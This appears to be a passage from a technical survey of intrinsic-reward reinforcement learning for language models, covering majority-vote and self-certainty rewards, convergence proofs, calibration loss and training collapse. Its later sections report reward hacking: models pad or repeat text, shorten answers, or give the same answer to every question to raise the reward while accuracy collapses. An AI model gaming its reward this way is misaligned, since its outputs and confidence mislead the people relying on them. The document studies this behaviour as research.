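All three rewards sharpen the model's preferences, but with longer responses they may favour different answers. Suppose a model reaches answer A through 60 different solutions with probability 0.01 each, and answer B through 10 solutions with probability 0.04 each. Answer A has 60% of the probability and will usually win the vote. The log-probability reward favours the solutions that reach B, because each is more likely than any solution that reaches A. If the solutions are equally long and the reward is a solution's total log-probability, one full update with $\beta = 1$ squares each solution's probability and then rescales, which raises B from 40% to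 73%.

### Testing the convergence theorem

He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer stays the same and its share, $p$, rises in every round, then $p$ converges to 1 and $1-p$ is eventually multiplied by about $e^{-1/\beta}$ each round. Responses that lead to the majority answer keep their relative probabilities from the starting model. The final model is therefore certain of its answer but can still reach it through many lines of reasoning, so agreement among samples can be 1 while token probabilities in the reasoning stay well below 1.

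Full updates behave this way. In the example with $\beta = 1$, the remainder falls from 0.40 to 0.197, then to 0.083 and 0.032. The ratios of each value to the one before are 0.49, 0.42 and 0.39, approaching $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$.

Real training takes small gradient steps, and for these it isn't enough to assume that the share rises every round, because it could level off below 1. A share that goes 0.60, 0.65, 0.675, 0.6875 and so on, with each increase half the previous one, never passes 0.70.

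The proof in the paper's appendix actually uses a stronger assumption. It requires each step to cover at least a fixed fraction $\eta_{\min}$ of the distance to the full update. One printed inequality is still too strong for the early rounds, but a bound based on the starting share $p_0$ repairs it. With $\alpha = e^{1/\beta}$, each round multiplies the remainder by at most

$$1 - \eta_{\min}\,\frac{(\alpha-1)\,p_0}{1+(\alpha-1)\,p_0}$$

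This number is below 1 and does not change between rounds, so the share converges to 1. But it converges more slowly than in the theorem. If every step covers a tenth of the distance and $\beta = 1$, the remainder eventually shrinks by about 6% per round, compared with 63% for full updates.

Even the stronger assumption can fail. If each of two answers has its own logit and training takes plain gradient steps, each step covers a smaller fraction of the remaining distance to 1 as the share grows. The share still converges to 1, but more slowly than at any geometric rate.

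He et al. tested the theorem by training on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per vote. The majority answers began with 7% to 15% of the samples. Their shares rose at each of the first ten steps and reached 98.5% to 99.8% by step 50, and no majority answer changed. Between steps 20 and 50, the share of samples with other answers shrank by roughly 8% to 12% per step, which is close to a geometric decline. However, four problems are a small test, and ordinary runs use far fewer samples per vote.

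In a second check, which came close to a full update, the model answered 1,024 problems eight times each, and the researchers then made 1,024 updates with the rewards from that single round of votes. The majority-vote reward reached 1.0, as the formula predicts, but accuracy on three competition benchmarks fell to zero. The formula does not predict that loss because it treats every question separately, so at worst the model would always give the answer that already had the majority on each question.

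### When a small vote picks the other answer

The assumption of a stable majority holds only when each vote includes many samples. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the model's most likely answer from the answer that wins a particular vote. When there are only two possible answers, the most likely answer is correct if a single sample is right more than half the time, but a vote can still pick the other answer by chance. If the model gives one answer with probability 0.6, a vote of seven samples picks the other answer 29% of the time, and the update then favours the less likely answer.

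*PowerFlow* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) averages over all possible votes, so its proof doesn't need to assume that the majority is stable or that its share rises. The proof covers only full updates from the current model, whereas the one by He and colleagues also allows partial steps. Any set of samples in which a less likely answer beats the most likely one is less probable than the same set with the two counts swapped. The most likely answer therefore earns more reward on average, and its share converges to 1. The theorem explicitly leaves out the noise of actual votes.

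Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, study that noise. They trained three models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, without a KL penalty and usually with eight samples per vote. The answer was a single letter, so they could follow its exact probability. In the simplest version of their theory, each answer has its own logit, and the chance that the runner-up overtakes the initial leader is

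$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the starting gap between the two logits, $\eta$ the step size, $\sigma$ the accumulated noise of the votes, and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. If the logits start equal, each answer is equally likely to win. Smaller steps favour the leader because the noise averages out over many votes. In one simulated question whose top two answers started close together, the runner-up won 30% of the runs.

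In a real network, answers share parameters, so lowering the probability of the trailing answers also changes the gap between the top two. This can make the runner-up more likely to win than the initial leader. Training many questions together adds interference. In sets of 64 questions, the initial leader won on 68% of them, compared with 83% without shared parameters. The sets deliberately included many questions where the top two answers started close together, so both percentages would probably be higher on a typical benchmark.

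The assumption of a stable majority thus failed on about a third of the questions in those sets, but confidence still rose. Hwang and colleagues counted a question as decided when one letter reached a probability of 0.95. They continued training on some sets to 300 steps, and no other letter overtook the winner in any of the 1,792 decided questions.

### What a KL penalty can hold back

He and colleagues reset the reference to the current model in every round, so the penalty limits how far the model can move in each round but not in total. With a fixed reference model, as long as the majority answer stays the same, every round has the same optimum and the odds of that answer cannot exceed $e^{1/\beta}$ times their starting value. With $\beta = 1$, a majority share of 0.60 rises to 0.80 and stops there.

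| $\beta$ | Largest factor on the odds | Limit from 0.60 | Limit from 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| 0.04 | $7 \times 10^{10}$ | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 |
| 0.005 | $7 \times 10^{86}$ | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 |

The bottom two rows use the settings from DeepSeek's original GRPO run and Intuitor's main experiments. The limit exists at these settings but is too close to 1 to matter.

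A small penalty also does little to slow the rise in confidence during training. With two possible answers, it cancels a fraction of the reward's push equal to $\beta$ times the change in log-odds so far. When an answer's share has risen from 0.60 to 0.9999, the log-odds have changed by 8.8, so a penalty with $\beta = 0.005$ cancels only about 4% of the push. GRPO weakens the penalty's relative effect further by dividing rewards by their standard deviation. For rewards of 0 and 1, that deviation is at most 0.5, so the division at least doubles the reward's push.

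He and colleagues used no KL penalty in their default runs. Adding one with $\beta = 0.005$ delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. They attribute the small benefit to a conflict between the reward and the penalty that makes training oscillate, but it may be small just because the penalty was weak.

If the reward is a response's log-probability, the effect of a fixed reference also depends on which model computes the reward. Chen and colleagues consider the case where a frozen copy of the starting model computes it. Training then stops at a power distribution, in which each response's probability is proportional to its starting probability raised to the power $1 + 1/\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, two equally long responses that start at probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 would end at 0.69 and 0.31. With $\beta = 0.005$, the exponent is 201, and the first response gets practically all the probability.

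When the model being trained computes its own reward, the push is stronger because the reward for a likely response grows as the response becomes more likely. The objective can be rewritten as

$$(\beta - 1)\,H(\pi) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the whole distribution over responses. Only a $\beta$ above 1 rewards keeping some entropy. At 1 or below, the optimum puts all the probability on the response that was most likely at the start. That response may simply be very short.

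### The cost to calibration

Suppose every question has two possible answers, and the model gives its favourite a probability of 0.6. If the model is well calibrated, the favourite is correct on 60% of the questions. A sampled answer is then correct with probability

$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$$

The model's mean confidence in its sampled answers is also 0.52, because 60% of the samples have confidence 0.6 and the other 40% have confidence 0.4. The gap between confidence and accuracy is therefore zero.

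After full sharpening, the model always gives the answer to which it originally assigned the highest probability. Sampled accuracy rises to 0.60, but confidence rises to 1.00, a gap of 0.40, and the Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.40. The model has learned nothing new about which answer is correct. Sampled accuracy rises only because the model no longer samples the second most likely answer, and greedy decoding would have scored 60% from the start.

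Most of the gap appears early. With full updates at $\beta = 1$, the gap is 0.12, 0.26 and 0.34 after one, two and three rounds, while sampled accuracy rises to 0.56, 0.58 and 0.59.

The next table keeps the starting probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4 and changes only how often the favourite is correct. A negative gap means underconfidence.

| Favourite correct on | Accuracy before → after | Confidence before → after | Gap before → after |
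|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of questions | 0.59 → 0.95 | 0.52 → 1.00 | −0.07 → 0.05 |
| 60% of questions | 0.52 → 0.60 | 0.52 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.40 |
| 30% of questions | 0.46 → 0.30 | 0.52 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 0.70 |

Confidence changes in the same way in every row. The first row resembles pretrained models on grade-school mathematics, where Nakkiran and colleagues found that the most common answer was nearly always right despite weak agreement. Sharpening greatly improves such a model's accuracy and does little harm to its calibration. In the third row, the model's most common answer is usually wrong, and accuracy falls as the calibration gap grows.

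For a calibrated model with two possible answers and a favourite at probability $q$, full sharpening raises sampled accuracy by $(1-q)(2q-1)$ and creates a gap of $1-q$ between confidence and accuracy. The gap is larger than the accuracy gain whenever $q < 1$. At $q = 0.75$, accuracy rises by 12.5 points and the gap is 25 points.

Noisy votes widen the gap between confidence and accuracy. If the runner-up won the vote on 30% of the calibrated questions, regardless of which answer was correct, final accuracy would be 0.54. Confidence would still be 1.00, so the gap would be 0.46.

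A model's confidence can still discriminate between questions after it is no longer calibrated. Each full update adds the same amount, $1/\beta$, to the log-odds of every majority answer, so an answer that started with a share of 0.9 stays ahead of one that started at 0.6. After ten updates with $\beta = 1$, however, both shares exceed 0.9999. If confidence is measured by agreement among 64 samples, the samples would almost always be unanimous on both questions, and the measure could no longer rank them.

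These calculations concern token probabilities and agreement among samples, and make no prediction about stated confidence.

### Rewards for low entropy and self-certainty

The proof for majority voting doesn't cover every intrinsic reward. He and colleagues sketch an extension to rewards that increase with a response's probability, but note that self-certainty needs separate treatment because an unlikely response can also score highly. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025; not the group that introduced EMPO) analyse self-certainty and two entropy rewards by examining how an update changes the model's entropy.

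Their starting point is an approximation for a small update in a tabular softmax model, which has a separate logit for every choice in every context:

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\text{Cov}\bigl(\log \pi(a),\, \Delta\theta_a\bigr)$$

Here $\Delta\theta_a$ is the change in the logit of choice $a$, and the covariance uses the model's own probabilities as weights. Entropy falls if the logits of likely choices rise more than those of unlikely ones. A real language model shares parameters across contexts, so an update in one context also affects others, and the approximation ignores these side effects.

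The first proposition follows almost directly from the definition of the reward. If the reward is negative average token entropy, the expected reward is the negative of the model's entropy, so maximising the reward minimises the entropy.

**Self-certainty.** The proof of the second proposition differentiates self-certainty with respect to each logit. With $K$ possible choices, this derivative is $\pi(a) - 1/K$. Training therefore raises the logits of choices with probability above $1/K$ and lowers those below it, so the covariance is positive and entropy falls.

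**Response log-probability.** The third proposition covers the average log-probability per token. It assumes natural policy gradient, an algorithm that in this setting raises each response's logit in proportion to its advantage. If more probable responses earn higher rewards, the covariance is again positive. This condition holds for responses of equal length but can fail when lengths differ. For example, a response of ten tokens, each with probability 0.8, is more probable than a response of a hundred tokens, each with probability 0.95, but the longer response has the higher average log-probability and earns more reward.

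The self-certainty proof also differs from how Intuitor trains. In the proof, the logits change to increase the reward directly, whereas Intuitor uses GRPO, which treats each reward as a fixed number and only compares sampled responses. When the answer is a single token, all samples come from the same distribution and have the same self-certainty, so GRPO doesn't update the model. The same happens when the reward is based on token entropy.

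In longer responses, GRPO reinforces early choices that lead to confident text later. This can temporarily raise entropy at the point of choice. Suppose a model opens with "First" 70% of the time and "Let" 30% of the time, and its predictions are more confident after "Let". As training makes "Let" more likely, the entropy of the opening word rises from 0.61 nats to 0.69 nats, when the two words are equally likely, and then falls as "Let" becomes the more likely opening.

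The propositions therefore explain the general direction of training but do not guarantee that every step lowers entropy. Zhang and colleagues trained open models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, and entropy fell steadily under all three rewards despite a KL penalty of 0.005. The entropy curve closely tracked the average reward.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, do minimise entropy directly, without GRPO. For one token distribution, a small step changes the logit of token $k$ in proportion to

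$$p_k\,(\log p_k + H)$$

Entropy minimization raises a token's logit if the token's probability is above $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, and lowers it if the probability is below. For probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the threshold is about 0.39, so only the first token's logit rises, whether or not that token is correct. Gao and colleagues found that this training skewed the logits of Qwen2.5-Math-7B towards high values, while reinforcement learning with labels shifted them the other way. The skew describes all the logits together and does not measure calibration, but the contrast fits the idea that training with ground truth can lower the probability of a wrong token the model favours.

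### Training on the same samples without a reward

Learning from one's own output does not by itself raise confidence. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, point out that if a model imitates exact samples from its own distribution, the expected gradient is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\bigr] = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y)}{p_\theta(y)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

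If a model gives answer A probability 0.6 and answer B probability 0.4, imitating a sample of A raises A's logit by 0.4 units, and imitating a sample of B lowers it by 0.6 units. Because the model samples A 60% of the time, these changes average to $0.6 \times 0.4 - 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0$.

A majority-vote reward removes the second term when A wins the vote, because samples of B get no reward, so the average push on A's logit becomes +0.24. Labelled reinforcement learning gives the same +0.24 if A is correct, but −0.24 if B is correct. The systematic rise in confidence therefore comes from the choice of which samples to reward.

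The identity holds only on average and only when samples come from the model's unmodified distribution. Finite samples still add random changes. Many systems also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a set probability, such as 0.95. A token with probability 0.96 is then chosen every time, and imitation raises its probability further. Low-temperature sampling has a similar effect. At a temperature of 0.5, the model in the example would choose A 69% of the time, and A's logit would rise by 0.09 units on average without any reward.

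The identity also fails when a model trains twice on the same samples, because the first pass changes the model and the samples no longer come from its current distribution. Sumit and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence in their self-training experiment mainly to this repetition and partly to top-p sampling.

### Twenty-five problems, one at a time

He et al. tested whether training corrects mistakes or mainly strengthens existing preferences. They took 25 random problems from MATH500 and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each one for 100 epochs. Each update used eight sampled responses, and the reward for a response was its average log-probability. During training, they recorded whether the greedy answer and the highest-reward sample were each correct.

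Training corrected the greedy answer in 2 of the 25 cases and made it wrong in 1. In the other 22, it strengthened the model's existing preference, whether right or wrong. Confidence also rose in the three cases where correctness changed.

The corrections are compatible with sharpening because the greedy answer does not always have the highest reward. Greedy decoding chooses one token at a time and can miss a response with a higher average log-probability. On the two corrected problems, the highest-reward sample was usually right even while the greedy answer was wrong. On the problem that went from right to wrong, the highest-reward sample alternated between correct and incorrect.

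In a follow-up, the researchers again trained the same model on one problem at a time, this time using six problems for which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong. They then tested it on two other problems, and its answers to both changed from wrong to right. An update that strengthens a mistake on one question can thus help on another, an effect that analysing a single question would not reveal. However, the two test problems were the same ones that training had corrected in the first experiment, so the model was already known to favour their correct answers under this reward.

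## How accuracy rises and then falls as training continues

In long runs on thousands of questions, accuracy often rises for a while and then falls, and in some runs it reaches zero while the model's confidence keeps rising. Much of the early gain comes from the model finishing its answers in the requested form. Final accuracy is often much lower than the share of questions on which the model's most frequent answer is right, which is where accuracy would settle if intrinsic rewards only strengthened that answer. The worst collapses seem to happen when the model starts giving the same wrong answer to many questions.

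### Two long runs with majority voting

He and colleagues compared majority-vote rewards with ground-truth rewards by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 competition problems. Each step used 64 problems with eight samples per problem and no KL penalty. They measured accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, averaging over 32 sampled answers to each problem. Early in training, the accuracy reached with majority-vote rewards matched or beat the accuracy reached with ground-truth rewards. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Entropy also dropped faster than in training with ground-truth rewards.

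To check whether poor settings caused the decline, the researchers varied the sampling temperature, mini-batch size, KL penalty and number of samples for five intrinsic rewards. When they updated the model after each problem in a batch, instead of once for all 64, the later updates relied on samples and rewards from an outdated model, and majority voting collapsed within 20 steps. Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 or 0.8 also made voting unstable, while 1.2 kept it stable for longer but lowered the peak. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. Even with the most stable combination, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. He et al. suggest that the limit may be fundamental rather than a matter of engineering. They tested this on one small model, but the tuning makes a simple set-up mistake an unlikely explanation.

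These runs also measure calibration, although the researchers did not present them that way. The mean majority-vote reward is the average share of samples that give the most common answer, so it equals the model's mean confidence as measured by agreement. He and colleagues also recorded how often the most common answer was correct. Subtracting that accuracy from the reward gives the gap between confidence and accuracy, which widens if the reward rises while accuracy falls. The researchers call this pattern reward hacking, the usual term for raising a reward without improving what it is supposed to measure.

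Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, saw a similar pattern in a larger model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority votes over 32 samples and averaged its accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. When they trained on DAPO, accuracy roughly doubled, peaking after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the final level reached with ground truth. It then collapsed, just as the reward and the KL divergence from the starting model jumped. When they trained on MATH, an easier set, peak accuracy matched that of training with ground truth, but it also collapsed when training continued for more than two passes through the data.

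Step counts are hard to compare across papers because the number of problems per step can differ. The last row of the table comes from a self-certainty run in Zhang and colleagues' *No Free Lunch*, which also contains the entropy proofs.

| Model | Reward | Training problems | Problems per step | Timing | Problems seen by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Majority vote | DAPO | 64 | Collapse near step 1,000 | about 64,000 |
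| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Majority vote | DAPO | 16 | Peak at steps 400–600 | 6,400–9,600 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-certainty | MATH | 128 | Peak near step 20 | about 2,600 |

The first row shows the most stable settings the researchers found and gives the time of collapse rather than the time of the peak. Even so, the timing varies so much that no fixed number of steps is safe for every model and reward.

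### Where the early gain comes from

Zhang and colleagues trained several models on MATH and tested them every 20 steps with greedy decoding. They sorted Qwen2.5-3B's answers to MATH500 by whether each was correct and whether it put the final answer in a box, as requested.

| Step | Right, correct format | Right, wrong format | Wrong, correct format | Wrong, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
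| 0 | 260 | 31 | 169 | 36 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 204 | 2 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 233 | 2 | 261 |

A benchmark that accepts only correctly formatted answers shows a rise from 260 to 288 in the first 20 steps. But the total number of right answers went from 291 to 289, so the whole gain came from formatting. By step 40 the formatting benefit was used up and the total had fallen to 261. (The paper's text gives 235 for step 40 because its table swaps the totals for right and wrong answers.)

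When a response had the wrong format, the model had often run out of tokens. In one example, the untrained Qwen3-1.7B correctly calculated a product of sines in about 2,900 tokens, then began checking the result by another method and hit the 3,072-token limit before boxing the answer. After 40 steps of training with a token-entropy reward, it reached the same answer in a short derivation and boxed it.

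Another example shows how the same change can later do harm. The task was to find the remainder of a polynomial division. The untrained model found the right answer, −13x + 3, and confirmed it by substituting two values of x, but again ran out of space. At step 40 it gave the right answer concisely. At step 80 it simplified 5x + 7x − 12x − 8x − 5x to −5x instead of −13x and finished without checking.

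Zhang and colleagues measured this change by counting 14 "transitional words", including "but", "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively". Models tend to be uncertain when they write these words, so rewarding confidence discourages their use. In the self-certainty runs, the frequency of these words on MATH500 fell from 0.054 to 0.034 in Qwen3-1.7B over 80 steps, and from 0.007 to 0.003 in Qwen2.5-3B. The researchers argue that having fewer second thoughts helps at first, because the model stops in time, but later hurts, because it no longer catches its mistakes. They call the two phases underconfidence and overconfidence, but these terms describe how the model reasons, since the researchers did not compare its confidence with its accuracy.

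The timing only partly supports this explanation. In Qwen3-4B, the frequency of transitional words fell from 0.053 to 0.044 by step 20 and then barely changed, but accuracy on MATH500 kept falling, from 57.1% at step 20 to 52.2% at step 80. Something other than the loss of these words must have contributed to that decline.

The decline after 20 steps is also less general than a summary suggests. The next table shows MATH500 accuracy for some of the runs.

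| Model | Reward | Step 0 | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-certainty | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Self-certainty | 58.7% | 62.1% | 57.1% | 56.3% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Self-certainty | 59.1% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 51.8% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Token entropy | 59.1% | 72.2% | 72.3% | 79.8% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | Self-certainty | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.0% |
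| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Self-certainty | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 53.4% | 49.6% |

Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math improved throughout training. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its strong knowledge of mathematics, which lets it reason well with fewer transitional words. It also had more to gain than most models from better formatting. Before training, it scored 53.2% on MATH500 but only 26.5% on the much easier GSM8K, and 20 steps of training raised its GSM8K score to 74.2%. The model is very unlikely to have learned that much arithmetic in 20 steps without seeing any correct answers, so much of the gain probably came from formatting.

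The most striking exception is Qwen3-4B trained with the token-entropy reward, which gained about 20 points on MATH500 in 80 steps. On AIME 2025, the same run rose from 50.0% to 61.5% by step 20 and then fell to 30.8%. The difference may come from the token limits, which were 3,072 on MATH500 and 20,480 on AIME. Shorter reasoning would help on MATH500 even if it made the model worse at hard problems. But AIME has only 30 questions, so a handful of answers accounts for the whole drop.

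The instruction-tuned model's accuracy fell from the start with all three rewards tested. It already followed the format, so it had little to gain. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between it and the base model to entropy. To test this, they averaged the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in various proportions and trained each mixture with self-certainty. Mixtures with up to 15% instruction-tuned weights improved markedly, while the one with 20% hardly improved. Starting entropy was 0.81 for the base model, 0.49 for the 15% mixture and 0.44 for the 20% mixture. The last two values are close, and adding instruction-tuned weights presumably also improves formatting, so the experiment does not show whether entropy or formatting explains the difference.

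Early gains come from sharpening as well as formatting. Sharpening raises accuracy on sampled answers whenever the model's most likely answer is usually right. He et al. and Shafayat et al. tested their models with sampled answers, so their measurements include this effect. Zhang et al. used greedy decoding, which excludes it.

Accuracy can rise very quickly under intrinsic rewards. In the Intuitor experiments by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B reached 61.8% on MATH500 and 81.1% on GSM8K after only 10 steps, compared with 59.6% and 75.8% for training with ground truth. After the full 58 steps, the Intuitor model was slightly below its early scores, while the model trained with ground truth had moved ahead of it. Almost all of the gain in mathematics from the self-certainty reward therefore came in the first sixth of the run.

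### How each reward fails

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five rewards, tuning the settings separately for each. The failures differed because each reward has its own shortcut, a change in the text that raises the score without improving the answer.

**Rewarding sequence probability leads to very short answers.** A short answer can have a higher total probability than a long one even if the model was less certain at every step. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-3B for the log-probability of the whole answer, response length and accuracy both dropped sharply.

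**Rewarding low average entropy leads to repetition.** Once a model has written a phrase several times, the next repetition is easy to predict. If an answer of 100 tokens has an average entropy of 0.5 nats, adding 300 tokens of repeated text at 0.01 nats each lowers the average to about 0.13 without changing the reasoning. Rewarding the average log-probability per token has the same weakness, and He and colleagues observed repetition with both rewards.

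The starting model affects how soon this happens. Qwen2.5-1.5B often repeated itself before any training, and when Zhao and colleagues trained it with an entropy reward, within a few updates it wrote the same character over and over, whatever the prompt. The larger Qwen2.5-3B reached about the same peak as with Intuitor, then declined steadily over two passes through the data while its responses grew longer. Some of the entropy runs by Zhang and colleagues failed in a less typical way, with extremely large gradients and a sudden drop in response length. With Qwen2.5-3B, training collapsed before step 20 under the average log-probability reward and before step 40 under the token-entropy reward.

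**Self-certainty and majority voting decline more slowly.** In their comparison, He and colleagues found that neither collapsed within one pass through DAPO. They suggest that self-certainty is a gentler reward because it measures distance from a uniform distribution, and that voting avoids token-level shortcuts because it depends only on the final answer. Self-certainty was also nearly unaffected by mini-batch size and the number of samples, although it brought little improvement.

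Other experiments with self-certainty give conflicting results. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for two passes over MATH, and its accuracy stayed near its peak. Zhang and colleagues used the same model, data, KL penalty and prompt format, but with eight samples per problem instead of seven, and accuracy on MATH500 had fallen below its starting level by step 60. Neither paper explains the difference, so one laboratory's stable run is weak evidence that the method is stable.

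The clearest failure appears in a later study, *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which trained three models with Intuitor on MATH. All three improved early and then deteriorated to varying degrees. In runs with Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, self-certainty, a measure of the model's confidence, kept rising while accuracy on the MATH validation problems fell to zero.

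Intuitor still improves accuracy in the paper's main results, because Lu and colleagues report the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy. At that checkpoint, Intuitor raised Qwen3-1.7B's average over 12 benchmarks from 39.2% to 43.5%. Choosing the best checkpoint requires correct answers to the validation problems, and a developer without them might train past the peak.

Lu and colleagues also examined which parts of a response make self-certainty unreliable. They ranked the tokens in each response by self-certainty and trained separate models, each rewarded for self-certainty in only one band of the ranking. With the most certain 10% of tokens, accuracy rose quickly and later fell substantially. With the least certain 10%, the model kept more of its early gain and ended at about 60% validation accuracy. This may be because a model can easily add more tokens that are almost certain,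 such as repeated formulas, whereas its least certain tokens are more likely to be where it makes a real decision.

Training stability also depends on which model scores the answers. When Zhao and colleagues used a frozen scorer, the model began to pad its answers with already solved problems around step 100. Training remained stable when the current model was the scorer. They conclude that a reward that changes with the model resists exploitation. But runs by Lu and colleagues show that Intuitor can still fail completely when training continues.

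### How a wrong answer takes over the vote

A majority vote can reward a wrong answer for two reasons. The wrong answer may be the model's most probable one, or the right answer may be the most probable but, by chance, appear less often in the samples than a wrong one. The table shows how often each case produces a wrong pseudo-label when a question has two possible answers and the model gives its more probable answer 60% of the time.

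| Samples in the vote | Wrong label if the favourite is right | Wrong label if the favourite is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 29% | 71% |
| 31 | 13% | 87% |
| 63 | 5% | 95% |

Voting over more samples nearly eliminates the chance that the model's favourite answer loses through bad luck, but it also makes that answer more certain to win when it is wrong. More samples should therefore delay the collapse if bad luck drove it, and hasten it if wrong favourites did.

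He et al. found that training with majority voting collapsed sooner when they used more samples per problem. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples and within 220 with 16, but stayed stable for the whole pass through the data with eight or fewer. They explain that a larger vote pushes the model more strongly and consistently towards the majority answer. Unlucky votes may still do some damage, but they cannot be the main cause of collapse in these runs.

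Wrong favourites alone cannot explain the collapse either. For accuracy to reach zero, training has to replace right favourites with wrong answers.

The outputs that Shafayat and colleagues inspected after the collapse suggest how this happens. The model wrote a string of essentially random tokens and then gave the same final answer to nearly every question. A model that always gives the same answer earns the maximum majority-vote reward, whatever the question, because all its answers match the majority.

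A calculation shows how one answer could spread across questions. Suppose "0" is the model's most common answer to a few questions and a rare answer to many others, and that all questions share part of its logit. Where "0" has a probability of 0.40 and wins the vote, the average push on its logit is 0.40 × 0.60 = +0.24. Where it has a probability of 0.05 and loses to an answer with a probability of 0.60, the average push is −0.05 × 0.60 = −0.03. One question on which "0" wins cancels out eight on which it loses. If "0" becomes more likely everywhere, it starts to win votes on new questions, and each new win adds to the upward push.

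This outcome isn't inevitable. On questions where another answer wins, the push against "0" grows as "0" becomes more common, and a strong favourite can stay ahead. But once every sample gives "0", every advantage is zero, so the reward can no longer move the model away from "0".

An experiment with frozen labels supports this account. Shafayat and colleagues took majority votes from the model before training and used those labels throughout, which made training much more stable. Answering "0" then gets no reward on questions where the original vote chose another answer, so the model cannot increase its reward by answering "0" to every question.

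This is consistent with the Intuitor result, even though the frozen scorer caused the collapse there, because the two methods freeze different things. A frozen vote sets one target answer for each question, and adding text does not change whether the model's answer matches it. A frozen self-certainty scorer assigns a number to any text, so the model can learn to produce text that scores highly for the wrong reasons.

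In the collapsed outputs, the samples agree almost perfectly, so confidence measured by agreement is close to 1. But the random tokens before the answer have very high entropy, so the average token probability over the whole response would be low. Calibration drift could therefore look extreme by the first measure and slight by the second.

Models may collapse sooner when the training problems are hard. Shafayat et al. suspect that learning to be consistent is easier than learning to solve hard problems, which would explain why their model collapsed sooner on DAPO than on MATH. The amount of data also matters. He et al. saw no collapse with 128 or fewer training problems. In a separate comparison, they trained for one pass on each of four datasets. The two largest, with about 40,000 and 56,000 problems, led to clear reward hacking, while MATH and DAPO did not. But one pass through a larger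 dataset takes more steps, so longer training alone could explain that result.

### Differences between Qwen and Llama

To compare model families, He and colleagues trained 11 Qwen and Llama models on DAPO with majority voting. They tracked reward accuracy, the share of individual rewards that match those computed from the ground truth.

Qwen2.5-1.5B's reward accuracy fell to nearly zero by step 200, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on long worked solutions, stayed above 0.8 throughout. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40. Tulu 3, a supervised fine-tuned version, improved at first and collapsed later. Of the Llama models, the base version failed first, followed by a version with extra mathematical pretraining, the supervised fine-tuned version and finally the instruction-tuned one.

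Instruction tuning did not protect the Qwen models in the same way. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B both reached near-total agreement by step 180. The majority-vote reward stayed between 0.3 and 0.6 in the mathematics-specialised and distilled versions.

He et al. conclude that Qwen models are fundamentally more stable than Llama models, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model family. The main Llama models have 8 billion parameters and the Qwen2.5 models have 1.5 billion, and the two fine-tuned models were trained on very different data. Most of these runs also lasted only one pass through the data, and Qwen3-1.7B-Base was stable for that long before collapsing after about four passes.

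Smaller models stayed stable for longer in these experiments. Qwen3-1.7B-Base remained stable for much longer than Qwen3-4B-Base, and a 3-billion-parameter model derived from Llama lasted about 40 steps longer than its 8-billion-parameter counterpart. The researchers suggest that larger models are more sensitive to noisy pseudo-labels. Training settings may also matter. When Zhao and colleagues first applied their recipe for small models to Qwen2.5-7B, the model collapsed almost immediately. Even before this training, it tended to solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one, and training made this worse. They got stable runs by simplifying the prompt, lowering the learning rate to 1e-6 and sampling 16 responses per problem.

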